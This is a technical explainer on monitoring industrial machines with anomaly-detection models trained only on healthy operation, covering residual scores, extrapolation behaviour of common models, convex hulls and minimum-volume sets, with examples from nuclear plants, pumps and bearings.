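# Monitoring machines with models trained only on normal operation: limits outside the training range, and why a narrow model can detect faults better

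## How a monitor learns what normal operation looks like

Condition monitoring means watching a machine's sensors for signs of a developing fault, so that staff can repair the machine before it breaks down. The oldest method, still common, is to set a fixed limit on each reading, so that an alarm sounds if, for example, a bearing grows hotter than a set temperature. *An Applied Strategy for Using Empirical and Hybrid Models in Online Monitoring* (Al Rashdan, Abdel-Khalik and colleagues, 2020) describes such limits in nuclear plants as inexpensive and easy to understand, but coarse. Plants set the limits wide enough to tolerate routine changes, so the limits mostly catch readings that are grossly wrong.

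A newer class of software learns from a plant's records how its readings normally move together, and raises an alarm when they stop doing so. The alarm can come well before any single reading reaches its limit. The vendor Curtiss-Wright presented one such product to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in May 2026. According to the NRC's *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026), bad or unreliable instruments, rather than machine faults, cause most of the product's alarms.

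### Years of healthy data and a handful of faults

Plants seldom have enough labeled fault examples to train a model that distinguishes faults from healthy running. Jensen, Hammershøi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* that manufacturers design industrial equipment to run reliably, and that wear often takes months or years to cause an observable fault. The records are therefore overwhelmingly of healthy operation.

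Normal records can far outnumber faulty ones. In May 2018, two of the four fan units that cool the containment of a US boiling-water reactor broke down about two weeks apart, and the plant shut down for six days. Al Rashdan and colleagues gathered 32,349,861 sensor records from the years around these events, and the two breakdowns were the only mechanical failures in them. Ifeanyi and Coble, in *Robust Fault Detection with One-Class Training*, studied pump screens that clog with debris at the Hope Creek nuclear plant, where hourly data run from 2010 to 2021. They picked the months in which one pump's screen clogged most often and still found only seven faulty ten-day samples in 2014 and four in 2018.

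Usable examples of faults are also scarce in wind power. In *CARE to Compare*, Gück, Roelofs and Faulstich (2024) published 89 years' worth of operating data from 36 turbines, including 44 labelled periods leading up to a fault. But they selected the data to contain as many faults as possible, so an ordinary operator's archive will contain fewer for its size. The 44 cases are also hard to pool because they cover several types of fault on three wind farms, where the number of data columns per turbine ranges from 86 to 957.

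*Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) gives a rough idea, from simulated data, of how many faults are enough to learn from. Methods that ignore fault labels did best with fewer than 20 faulty examples, and methods that use the labels improved greatly at around 30 to 50. These numbers will differ from plant to plant, but two fan failures are clearly too few.

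Faults are so varied that even a decent collection of examples would leave gaps. Records of bearing failures, for instance, are little help in detecting a leaking seal. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, note that labelled anomalies, where they exist at all, usually fail to represent everything that can go wrong. Engineers therefore usually model healthy behaviour and treat departures from it as suspect. They fit this normal-operation model only to data from periods when they judged the equipment healthy, a procedure also known as one-class training. The prototype telescope ASTRI-Horn is a typical candidate for this approach. According to *Multivariate time-series forecasting of ASTRI-Horn monitoring data* (2026), three serious problems have halted the telescope since it began operating, while healthy readings have been plentiful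 since September 2022, and its model uses only the healthy readings.

Deciding which data counts as healthy takes judgement, and the result is sometimes rough. For one of their wind farms, Gück and colleagues had a fault logbook but no record of when each fault began to develop. To keep early symptoms out of the training data, they marked the 14 days before each logged fault as faulty and the three days after it as service time. A fault that took longer than two weeks to develop could still have left traces in the data labelled normal.

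### From sensor readings to an alarm

*Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring* (Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple monitor that NRC staff built for the recirculation pumps of a boiling-water reactor. They used a training simulator in place of a real plant, ran it at full power for about four hours, and recorded seven readings every second: the reactor's power and, for each of two pumps, the flow and two seal pressures. They then trained a neural network to take in a few seconds of these readings and reproduce them.

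For each new stretch of readings x, the network produces a rebuilt version x̂. The residual is the measured value minus the value the model expects, x − x̂. Squaring the residuals and averaging them over all N values gives a single anomaly score, which grows as the readings fit the learned description of normal less well:

s = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

The monitor raises an alarm when the score s exceeds a fixed alarm threshold. Villarreal and colleagues first set the threshold at the highest score from the training data, but random variation in healthy running triggered alarms, so they doubled the threshold. The monitor then caught the malfunction in all 27 simulated test runs, on average 7.4 seconds after it began. A higher threshold can miss small faults, however, because they raise the score only slightly.

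Other monitors follow the same sequence but vary the steps. Some models predict one reading from the others instead of rebuilding the whole input. For each cooling fan, Al Rashdan and colleagues predicted the temperature of the outgoing gas from about twenty other readings. They compared the spread of the residuals over ten days with their spread in healthy periods, and flagged the ten days if the difference was statistically significant. The method in *TARD* (2025) smooths the score over a window of readings so that one extreme value does not set off an alarm. According to *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026), which deals with industrial control systems, detection can fail in the model, in the reference for what normal residuals look like, or in the rules that turn residuals into alarms.

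Principal component analysis (PCA) is among the simplest models for the job. Sensors on one machine tend to rise and fall together, so a few directions of joint movement account for most of what the data do. Ifeanyi and Coble had 69 signals at 240 hourly steps, or 16,560 numbers per sample, and kept as many directions as it took to explain 95% of the variance in the healthy samples. PCA projects a new sample onto those directions and rebuilds it from the projection:

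x̂ = VVᵀ(x − μ) + μ

Here μ is the healthy average and the columns of V are the directions. The reconstruction leaves out any part of the sample that lies off these directions, and that part becomes the residual. Suppose two bearings have always warmed up together. If one now warms alone, the model reconstructs the sample poorly, even though each temperature is normal on its own and a fixed limit on each would miss the change.

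An autoencoder does the same with a neural network and can follow curved relationships as well as straight ones. Its encoder compresses the input into a smaller set of numbers, and its decoder expands these back to full size. Training adjusts both until healthy inputs come out nearly unchanged. The design dates from the 1980s, and Ruff and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with only linear layers recovers the same subspace as PCA. Both methods assume that a model fitted to healthy data will rebuild faulty data poorly. Training does not enforce this, because it only rewards rebuilding healthy data well.

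### Inside and outside the training range

The NRC staff's simulated reactor ran at 98.8% of full power, give or take half a percent, throughout the training run. Normal operation of real reactors also includes running at reduced power and, for many, a "coastdown" before refuelling, in which power gradually falls. A machine's operating domain is the full set of conditions in which it is meant to run, such as load, speed and weather. The training range is the part of that domain that the training data cover. Here the training range was a small part of the operating domain, and Villarreal and colleagues did not test the monitor at any other power level. Gück and colleagues took more care, giving every wind-turbine series a full year of training data so that it would include the seasons.

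It helps to separate operating variables, such as load or outside temperature, which change during normal operation, from monitored variables, such as bearing temperature, whose departure from the expected value may reveal a fault. *Conditional Anomaly Detection* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2007) describes a method that never counts operating variables as evidence of an anomaly, but uses them to determine which values of the monitored variables are normal. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a daily average temperature below freezing, which would be an anomaly in the Amazon rainforest but is normal in Antarctica.

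A monitor can err by raising an alarm while the equipment is healthy (a false alarm) or by raising none when there is a fault (a missed fault). Coverage is the share of healthy operating conditions that the model accepts as normal, and low coverage causes false alarms. Tightness is how little the model accepts beyond healthy operation, and low tightness causes missed faults. A model can easily achieve either one alone, by accepting every reading for perfect coverage or rejecting every reading for perfect tightness.

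Ruff and colleagues define the ideal normal region as all x for which p(x), the probability density of healthy readings, is above a chosen level. Everything else is an anomaly. For a plant, p should describe healthy readings across the whole operating domain, but the data come only from the training range.

The table lists the four situations a monitor can encounter. "Inside" and "outside" refer only to the operating variables, so a cracked bearing at a load within the training range belongs in the top row, no matter how unusual its temperature is.

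| Operating conditions | Healthy equipment | Faulty equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the training range | The monitor should stay silent. Random variation may still push the score over the threshold and cause a false alarm. | The monitor should raise an alarm. It misses the fault if the score rises too little or if no sensor responds to the fault. |
| Outside the training range | The monitor should report unfamiliar conditions without declaring a fault. The new conditions may raise the score by themselves and cause a false alarm. | The monitor should raise an alarm. It misses the fault if the model also fits the faulty readings well, and staff may blame a genuine alarm on the new conditions. |

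A poor choice of sensors can worsen the result in the top right cell, whichever model is used. When Villarreal and colleagues added a leaking heat-exchanger tube to their set of malfunctions, performance fell, probably because none of the seven readings reflected the leak well.

Al Rashdan and colleagues trained models to monitor a plant's cooling fans. They removed from the training data all hours in which the plant ran below 99% power, to get as clean a picture of healthy running as they could. They then tested the models on 56 ten-day windows, and the models flagged 20. Four of these preceded real failures, two of fans and two of sensors, and the models missed no known failure. In six, the plant had merely run at reduced power. The other ten had no known cause, though the researchers suspect that some contained real trouble that nobody had recorded.

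The score alone could not have separated the six reduced-power windows from the four failures. Jensen and colleagues write that a change in operating conditions can produce errors "indistinguishable from genuine faults". Ruff and colleagues make a similar point in theoretical terms. Some researchers distinguish an anomaly, which comes from a different process than the normal data, from a novelty, which belongs to a new form of normal and means the model needs updating. The methods for detecting the two are essentially the same, so telling them apart requires other information, such as a record of the plant's power level.

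### Predicting and monitoring

Suppose the reactor's operator wanted to use the fan models to plan cooling at 70% power rather than to monitor the plant. The models would have to predict the right gas temperature at 70%, and a large residual there would be a mistake. A model used for prediction or control must be right in new conditions, so engineers have good reason to distrust extrapolation, that is, prediction for inputs outside the training range. A monitor needs the same large residual, because it correctly shows that the plant is not running as it did in the training data.

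A monitor needs good predictions for healthy equipment over as much of the operating domain as possible. The expected temperature, for example, should follow load and weather, or every drop in power will bring an alarm. Song and colleagues warn that software soon falls into disuse if it reports too many unremarkable points, and Al Rashdan and colleagues say that excessive alarms can cost more than some equipment failures. But the expected value must not follow changes caused by a fault. A network that reconstructed every possible input perfectly would have no residuals, so it could not be used to detect faults.

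This is why narrow training data can hurt or help a monitor. The fan models raised alarms at reduced power because their training data included nothing similar. The data also included no failing fans, and about seven days before one of the two breakdowns, the measured temperature began to diverge from the prediction. Whether narrow training hurts or helps a given monitor depends on whether wider data would extend its description of normal only to more healthy conditions or also to faults.

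## What learned models predict outside their training range

The fan models at the nuclear plant had no training data from below 99% power, but still predicted a gas temperature for every hour the plant ran below that level. Those predictions depended mostly on the kind of model the researchers had chosen, because the data did not determine them. Many plants have the same gap in their data. *Extending Data-Driven Anomaly Detection Methods to Transient Power Conditions* (Farber, Al Rashdan and colleagues, 2023) reports that nuclear plants have run mostly at or near full power, and that the current practice is to turn this kind of monitoring software off when power drops.

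### A pump that has only run near full flow

When a pump drives water around a closed loop of pipes, the only losses in the loop are from friction, and these grow with the square of the flow, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Variable Speed Pumping* (2014). Power is pressure times flow, divided by the pump's efficiency, which stays constant in such a loop as the pump slows. Power therefore grows with the cube of the flow, or P = q³, where P and q are power and flow as fractions of their rated values.

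If the plant's records cover only flows from 95 to 100%, power rises from 0.86 to 1.00 along an almost straight curve. A line drawn between the curve's two ends is never off by more than 0.2% of rated power, so one could not tell the line from the cube using readings accurate to 1%.

Now the operator slows the pump to 60% flow. The true power is 0.6³, or 0.22. The line gives about −0.14, which would mean the pump was generating power. A nearest-neighbour model, which copies the stored record with the closest flow, gives 0.86.

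The pump is healthy, but the residual is −0.64 with the nearest-neighbour model and +0.36 with the line. Either residual would trigger an alarm at any sensible threshold set on the training data. Staff might look for opposite faults, because the pump appears to draw far too little power with the first model and far too much with the second. The nearest-neighbour model could also miss a real fault. If a fault made the pump draw 0.86 at 60% flow, four times what it should, the residual would be zero.

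*Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (Wei, Zampetakis and Sous, 2026) points out that if a model can be any function, some functions fit the training data exactly and take arbitrarily large values elsewhere. Extrapolation has a definite answer only after the modeller restricts the family of functions, and different restrictions give different answers.

### How common models continue beyond the data

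Kernel regression is a smoother relative of the nearest-neighbour model. It averages the stored values yᵢ, with a weight K that shrinks as the stored input xᵢ gets further from the new input x:

ŷ(x) = Σ K(x − xᵢ) yᵢ / Σ K(x − xᵢ)

A model that predicts by averaging stored values cannot predict anything higher than the largest stored value or lower than the smallest. If it has never stored a power below 0.86, it cannot predict 0.22. Auto-associative kernel regression, a common method for checking sensors in nuclear plants, has this limit because it predicts from a weighted average of historical data. *On-Line Monitoring to Detect Sensor and Process Degradation under Normal Operational Transients* notes that researchers have validated this kind of monitoring for steady operation but have published little on plants whose output follows demand.

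Decision trees have the same limit. A tree divides the inputs into boxes and predicts the average training value in each box. The outermost boxes extend indefinitely, so the prediction stays constant however far the input moves beyond the training range. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) tests a variant on the function 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃. The training inputs lay between 0 and 1, so the training values reached at most 6, apart from a little noise. In the hardest test, the inputs lay between 1.3 and 2, where the function is at least 7.8, so the plain tree could not predict any value correctly. Adding a Gaussian process to the tree substantially reduced the error.

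A Gaussian process starts from an assumed average m(x) and a kernel k, which specifies how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. Leaving out measurement noise, its prediction is

ŷ(x) = m(x) + k(x, X) k(X, X)⁻¹ (y − m(X))

where X and y are the training inputs and values. With the usual kernels, k(x, X) fades to zero as x moves away from the data. The second term then vanishes and the prediction returns to m(x), the average the engineer assumed at the start. The model's stated uncertainty grows at the same time, which could serve as a warning that the plant has left the training range. It is not a reliable measure of the error, though. In their tests, Wei and colleagues found that the stated uncertainty followed the shape of the error but understated its size.

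Most neural networks today use ReLU units or close relatives of them. A ReLU unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged, so a ReLU network's output is made up of flat pieces joined together. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that the predictions of very wide two-layer ReLU networks approach a straight line along any direction away from the origin. In experiments with many network sizes and training settings, the predictions became nearly linear almost as soon as the input left the training data. Straight lines fitted to the predictions in that region always explained more than 99% of the variation. The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

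They can extrapolate a linear function, but only if the training data extend in every direction. Xu and colleagues found much larger errors when one input had been constant throughout training, or when some inputs had always been negative. If a plant always runs at one speed, speed is a constant input in its training data.

A network that continues its slope beyond the training data can produce extreme outputs. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that for very wide ReLU networks, there are always training sets that make predictions grow without limit far from the data. Adding one layer normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside the network to a standard size, keeps the predictions bounded. In the paper's small experiments, ordinary networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the predictions of networks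 with layer normalisation quickly levelled off. This is useful in a controller, where an extreme output could move a robot arm violently. It helps a monitor less, because a healthy machine still gets a large residual if the prediction levels off at the wrong value.

The table applies these rules to the pump, assuming noise-free records.

| Model | What it does below 95% flow | Predicted power at 60% flow (truth: 0.22) |
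|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Repeats the closest record | 0.86 |
| Decision tree | Repeats the average of its lowest box | 0.86 to 0.93, depending on the size of the box |
| Gaussian process with a fading kernel | Returns to the assumed average | 0.93, if the engineer assumes the training average |
| Straight line, roughly what a ReLU network does | Continues the slope | −0.14 |
| Quadratic curve | Continues the slope and the bend | 0.27 |
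| P = aq³, with a fitted to the data | Follows the physical law | 0.22 |

All six models fit the training data well enough to pass an ordinary test on held-out records from the same range, if the tree's boxes are small and the Gaussian process follows the data closely.

### Confidence far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that ReLU classifiers can report high confidence on unfamiliar inputs, where low confidence would be more helpful. A classifier computes one score per class and converts the scores into confidences. Far from the data, the scores change linearly at different rates, so the gap between the highest score and the rest keeps growing. For almost any input, scaling it up far enough drives the confidence in one class towards 100%. Networks built from bump-shaped functions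 centred on the training points avoid this problem, because all the functions fade with distance and the confidence spreads evenly over the classes.

The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit. Images cannot, as the paper points out, and neither can most sensor readings.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied inputs with very many values, mostly images. They found that predictions instead moved towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best prediction a network could make without using the input, which for a network trained to minimise squared error is the average of the target values in the training data. The trend held across eight datasets, three ways of scoring errors during training and two kinds of network.

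The researchers traced this behavior to the networks' inner layers, whose weights respond mainly to the few directions in which the training data vary. An unfamiliar input has less in common with those directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's fixed constants largely determine the output. That output is close to the best single answer the network could give for every input. The pattern had exceptions, including images deliberately altered to mislead the network, and the researchers do not claim to know exactly when it holds.

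The two results are compatible because the inputs become unfamiliar in different ways. The proof about confidence scales up the same pattern indefinitely, while the image experiments use new patterns whose values stay within their ordinary limits. A model that predicts pump power from flow alone is probably closer to the first case, and one that takes hundreds of values from a vibration spectrum as input is probably closer to the second. Neither behaviour gives the right expected value for a healthy machine at a new load. Autoencoders are subject to the same uncertainty, so they may reconstruct some faulty readings well.

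### Comparisons from 2026

*TabularMath* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared many model families on tables made from 100 school-level word problems. Each table used a fixed calculation, such as a price with a discount and a tax. In each table, the models trained on the 102 rows with the lowest answers and then predicted the answers for the other 26, nearly all of which were higher than any answer in training. The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always predicting the average of the test answers.

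Averaging the five nearest neighbours gave a median R² of −4.03, and the four tree-based methods did about as badly. TabPFN v2.5, a large network trained in advance to predict from small tables, reached 0.76, down from 0.999 on rows inside the training range. Quadratic polynomials reached 0.94. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, did best and got every test answer exactly right on 72 of the 100 problems.

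More data from the same part of the range did little to improve predictions outside it. With sixteen times as many rows, TabPFN's share of exact answers rose by 22.5 percentage points inside the range and by 0.4 outside it. Another network, TabM, followed the trend better with more rows, but its R² reached only 0.455. Ten more years of full-power records are therefore unlikely to make a plant's predictions at 60% power much better.

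In a harder test, Wei and colleagues trained models on one side of a phase transition, such as the point where a magnet loses its magnetism, and tested them on the other side, where the system behaves in a qualitatively different way. On four of five systems, polynomials had typical errors of 2 to 12% of the natural variation, compared with 23 to 40% for a standard neural network. The network was more accurate on the fifth, a fluid layer heated from below. The true temperature profile on the unseen side does not depend on the heating, and the network's predictions happened to level off near it.

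Both comparisons favour simple formulas, partly because of the problems they test. Short calculations generated every table in *TabularMath*, and physical theory suggests a low-degree polynomial for some of the phase transitions. A gearbox with worn teeth and changing oil temperature may not follow any such formula. Still, the results show that a flexible model can be excellent inside the training range and much worse than a plain polynomial outside it.

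### Deciding what counts as outside

When there are several operating variables, the simplest way to check whether new data lie within the training range is to compare each variable with its own minimum and maximum in the training data. This check misses new combinations of values. For example, if a cooling system has run at full load only in winter and at half load in summer, full load on a hot day is new, even though the load and the temperature are each within their recorded limits.

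Such cases need not be rare. In *TabularMath*, 82% of the test rows kept every main input within its own training range, yet nearly all the answers lay above the training answers. Xu and colleagues give the example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts. The collection lacks whole combinations of features, and a network trained on it may extrapolate wrongly when one turns up.

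A stricter definition uses the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the training points. In two dimensions it looks like a rubber band stretched around them. By this definition, a model interpolates inside the hull and extrapolates outside it. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that the definition stops being useful when there are many variables. They cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds roughly

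2^(d/2) / d

For the 69 signals in the Hope Creek pump study, this comes to about 350 million points, or 40,000 years of hourly readings. This is only a rough guide, because the theorem describes the limit of very large d and real sensors do not vary independently. But correlation helps less than one might expect, because the number of points needed depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the data. The problem arises even when the points lie along a single curve, if the curve bends through many dimensions.

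Balestriero and colleagues also projected 50,000 images of handwritten digits onto random directions. With 10 directions, 83% of new digits fell inside the hull. The share was 12% with 20 directions and zero with 30. Networks still recognise such digits very accurately, so a prediction can be good even when the input lies outside the hull. *Over-parameterization (2022)* adds that test images lie outside the hull by a significant but limited distance, which suggests that an input's distance from the data is more informative than whether it lies inside the hull. According to *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning (2020)*, the hull is useless when the variables outnumber the records.

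A monitor that applied the hull test to all its sensors would report unfamiliar conditions almost constantly. Restricting the test to the operating variables makes it far more practical, because a pump may have only three or four. Even then, the hull can include gaps in the training data. If a machine has run only at 50% and 100% load, 75% lies inside the hull even though there are no records near that load.

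### What physical equations can and cannot repair

The last row of the pump table shows the benefit of a known equation. The model P = aq³ has only one unknown, which can be estimated from data at any flow. If the fitted curve is off by at most 1% of rated power in the training range, it is off by at most 0.2% at 60% flow. A general cubic with four free coefficients also contains the true law, but the same 1% error can grow to more than 130 times rated power. Wei and colleagues use a similar ratio, squared error outside the range to squared error inside it, which they call the transfer coefficient. Its worst-case value depends only on the family of functions and the two regions, so an engineer can calculate it before the plant runs at the new load. The calculation is valid only if the model's error belongs to the chosen family.

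The equation also has to be the right one. If the pump lifts water to a tank, part of the pressure, called static head, overcomes the height difference and does not fall with the flow. The U.S. Department of Energy warns that applying the usual scaling laws to such systems can lead to major errors. If static head makes up half of the rated pressure, power at 60% flow is at least 0.41 of rated power, almost twice what the cube law gives, although the two laws differ by no more than 5% of rated power in the training range.

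An engineer who is unsure how much of the pressure is static can fit both parts, with P = q(s + fq²). This form is correct for both pumps if efficiency stays constant. But q and q³ are similar between 95 and 100% flow, so the data determine the sum of s and f far better than their separate values. With this form, an error of 1% in the training range can become 7.5% at 60% flow. A few readings at lower flow would be enough to determine s and f separately.

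Engineers can also add physics to a neural network by training it to minimise both its distance from the measured data and the amount by which it violates a known equation at a set of chosen points. Fesser, Qiu and D'Amico-Wong (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained such physics-informed networks on the first half of a time period and tested them on the second. The networks extrapolated almost perfectly for one equation, which describes diffusion with a reaction, and much worse for two others, including Burgers' equation from fluid mechanics. In all four cases studied, the relative error grew exponentially after the training period ended. Larger networks, more sample points and longer training made no difference once the fit inside the training period was good.

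The networks did well when the solution kept the same mix of spatial frequencies and only weakened over time, but badly when the mix shifted. This is partly because training enforced the equation only in the first half of the period. Enforcing the equation at a point requires no measurement, so an engineer could also enforce it at loads the plant has never recorded, provided the equation holds there.

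A hybrid, or grey-box, model uses an equation for the main effect and a network for whatever remains. Outside the training range, the network part continues as a straight line or a constant, which can add error to a good equation's prediction. Wei and colleagues found that both a physics-informed and a grey-box network failed to predict the side of their phase transitions that was not in the training data. Xu and colleagues had more success building the known curve into the network's structure or inputs, so the network had to learn only a linear relationship. For the friction-only pump, this would mean feeding the network q³ instead of q.

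Many monitored variables have no equation precise enough to use. Bearing temperature, for example, depends on friction, lubricant, cooling and the condition of the bearing, and an engineer may know only that it should rise with load. That is enough to rule out some absurd predictions, but not to determine the expected temperature at a load the plant has never recorded.

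## Why a tight description of normal catches unknown faults

A monitor trained only at full load gives no reliable prediction for half load, but at full load it can detect faults that a more widely trained monitor misses, including kinds nobody has recorded. The fewer unhealthy readings fit the model, the more faults the monitor detects.

### A narrow and a pooled model of one bearing

Suppose a healthy bearing at full load averages 70 °C, with a standard deviation of 1 °C. One engineer fits a model to full-load records only and accepts anything within three standard deviations of the average, or 67 to 73 °C. If the readings follow a normal distribution, this range includes 99.73% of them. A second engineer pools the records from all loads and seasons, which average 62 °C with a standard deviation of 6 °C, so the same rule accepts 44 to 80 °C.

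A fault then adds 6 °C at full load, raising the reading to 76 °C. The narrow model raises an alarm because this is six standard deviations above its average. The pooled model does not, because its standard deviation is much larger and 76 °C is only 2.3 standard deviations above its average of 62 °C. The fault would have to add more than 10 °C to cross the pooled model's limit. The first engineer detects the fault without knowing whether lost grease, a misaligned shaft or something new caused it.

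Later the load drops and the bearing, now repaired, cools to 55 °C, so the narrow model raises a false alarm. This temperature is fifteen standard deviations from 70 °C, further away than the fault was, so any threshold high enough to prevent the false alarm would also miss the fault. At part load, the narrow model is useless for finding faults because it raises an alarm whether or not there is a fault.

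| | Narrow model | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Full load only | All loads and seasons |
| Accepted range | 67 to 73 °C | 44 to 80 °C |
| Faulty bearing at full load, 76 °C | Alarm | Missed fault |
| Healthy bearing at part load, 55 °C | False alarm | No alarm |
| Healthy readings over the whole year that fall outside the range | 83% | 0.3% |
| Share of a sensor's scale from 0 to 120 °C that the model accepts | 5% | 30% |

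The last two rows show coverage and tightness. The narrow model is six times as tight, but over a full year it rejects most of the healthy bearing's behavior.

### The smallest region that holds the healthy readings

Statisticians have a formal version of the tight description. Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, define a minimum-volume set as the smallest region that contains a required share of the data. If P(C) is the probability that a healthy reading falls in region C, and λ(C) is the volume of C, then

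C_α = arg min { λ(C) : P(C) ≥ 1 − α }

Here α is the share of healthy readings the engineer accepts leaving outside the region, which makes it the false alarm rate. Volume means length for one variable and area for two. For the bearing at full load, α is 0.27% and the smallest region runs from 67 to 73 °C, a length of 6 °C.

This region is the same as the ideal normal region of Ruff and colleagues, which contains every point where healthy readings are denser than some level. If a region includes a sparse patch and leaves out a dense one, swapping the sparse patch for just enough of the dense one keeps the same share of healthy readings in less space. When no such swap is possible, healthy readings are at least as dense at every point inside the region as at any point outside it.

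The minimum-volume set can consist of separate pieces. Suppose the machine had only two loads, and the bearing ran at about 58 °C for two thirds of the time and at about 70 °C for the rest. The pooled records would again average 62 °C, with a standard deviation of 5.7, and a three-deviation band would again miss a fault at 76 °C. The minimum-volume set would catch it, because it would include only a short range around 58 °C and another around 70 °C. The wider data would do no harm here; the band would miss the fault because the engineer had used it to summarise two separate groups of readings. When load and weather vary continuously, healthy readings fill the gap between the two ranges, and no description based on temperature alone can be both tight and complete.

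In practice the engineer must estimate the region from a sample of readings. One method in Scott and Nowak's paper divides the space into equal cells, sorts them by how many healthy readings each contains, and adds cells from the fullest down until they hold the required share, allowing for chance variation in the counts. It works well with few variables, but the amount of data it needs grows steeply as variables are added. For regions with reasonably smooth edges, the best attainable error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of readings and d the number of variables that matter. Halving the error therefore takes four times the data with two variables and about a thousand times the data with ten.

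### Why the smallest region is the best test

If faults are equally likely to produce any reading on the sensor's scale, the share of faults that the monitor misses equals the accepted region's share of the scale, which is 5% for the narrow model and 30% for the pooled one. Among regions with the same rate of false alarms on healthy readings, the smallest therefore misses the fewest faults. Scott and Nowak show that this smallest region, or minimum-volume set, is the acceptance region of the most powerful test of the healthy distribution against an even spread of readings, meaning the test that detects the even spread most often for a given rate of false alarms.

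Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, turned the same idea into a way of training and comparing monitors without any faulty data. They mix healthy readings with artificial ones drawn from the assumed spread, in proportions s and 1 − s, and train a classifier to separate the two. If h(x) is the density of healthy readings relative to the artificial ones, the probability that a reading at x is healthy is

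s·h(x) / (s·h(x) + 1 − s)

This exceeds one half exactly where h(x) is greater than (1 − s)/s. The boundary of the best possible classifier therefore follows a density level, which the engineer sets by choosing the mix.

The classifier's error rate can also be used to score any monitor. With equal numbers of healthy and artificial readings, it is the average of the share of healthy readings the monitor rejects and the share of the scale it accepts. At full load, the narrow bearing model has an error rate of 2.6% and the pooled model 15%. Over the whole year, the narrow model's error rate is 44% and the pooled model's is still 15%. The ranking reverses, although neither model has changed, because the score depends on which healthy readings the monitor will receive.

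Real faults are not evenly spread. Ruff and colleagues call the assumption that they are a default for engineers who know nothing about the faults, and point out that several popular methods rely on it implicitly. Knowing more about the faults can improve the test. If the engineer is sure that faults only heat the bearing, the best region accepts every cold reading and puts the whole allowance for false alarms at the hot end. This lowers the upper limit only slightly, from 73 to 72.8 °C, and a sensor that has come loose and reads 40 °C now passes as healthy.

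With many sensors, assuming that faults are evenly spread also makes loose models look better than they are. If ten independent sensors each had the two ranges from the bearing example, only about six in a million evenly spread faults would fall inside all ten pooled ranges, so even the loose model would look almost perfect. Real faults tend to shift a few readings slightly and leave the others unchanged, so they lie close to the healthy region, where the difference between tight and loose models matters most.

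*Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) reports that, for deep networks working with images, estimating the healthy region directly did not seem to beat training a classifier with natural images as stand-in anomalies. In theory, the direct approach should work better.

### Enlarging the region never moves a fault further away

A simpler argument for tightness needs no assumption about where faults fall. Many monitors score a reading by its distance from the accepted region, which is the distance to the nearest point inside it. If region C lies wholly within a larger region D, every point of C is also available in D, so

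dist(x, D) ≤ dist(x, C)

The faulty reading of 76 °C is 3 °C away from the narrow range and 0 °C from the pooled one. Adding points to the accepted region can only reduce a fault's distance from it or leave that distance unchanged. The same is true of healthy readings, for which a smaller distance is useful because it makes false alarms less likely.

Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, apply this to autoencoders, where the accepted region is the set of outputs the network can produce. They prove that, of all such sets that cover the healthy data, the one containing only healthy data puts every faulty input at the greatest distance from the set. The reconstruction error equals that distance only if the network maps each input to the nearest output it can produce, which real networks are not guaranteed to do.

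### What a classifier does with a fault it has never seen

A classifier trained on both healthy and fault records can miss faults unlike those in the records. Suppose the records contain healthy bearings at 70 °C and overheated ones at 85 °C, with the same small spread and equal weight. The classifier puts its boundary halfway, at 77.5 °C, so it labels the new fault at 76 °C as healthy. It also labels the loose sensor at 40 °C as healthy, with more confidence than it has for a normal reading, because 40 °C is further from the boundary.

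An ordinary classifier must assign every input to a class it knows. Training sets the boundary between healthy readings and recorded faults, but nothing in the data limits the healthy class in other directions. Ruff and colleagues therefore keep fault detection separate from classification even when labelled faults exist. They argue that detection should still aim to find the edge of normal, using known faults as extra information about where that edge lies. Known faults can improve detection considerably, but they can also mislead. Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller (2026) warn in *RangeAD* that settings tuned to known anomalies often fail on unforeseen ones.

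Their own method derives a description of normal from a trained classifier by running normal data through it and recording the range of values that each neuron produces. The anomaly score of a new input is the number of neurons whose values fall outside their recorded ranges. The classifier still gives the input one of the known labels, but a high score is a reason to distrust that label. On twelve tables of data, the method gave a random anomaly a higher score than a random normal case at least 79% of the time on average, compared with 76% for an autoencoder, the best of the alternatives. The lead is small, and the tables cover subjects such as baseball and weather rather than machines.

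### The wing sensors of the space shuttle Columbia

In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing its seven crew members. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing and breached its heat protection. Mission controllers saw no sign of the damage in the sensor data until re-entry, more than two weeks later, when a brake line in the left wing warmed slightly about seven minutes before the shuttle broke up.

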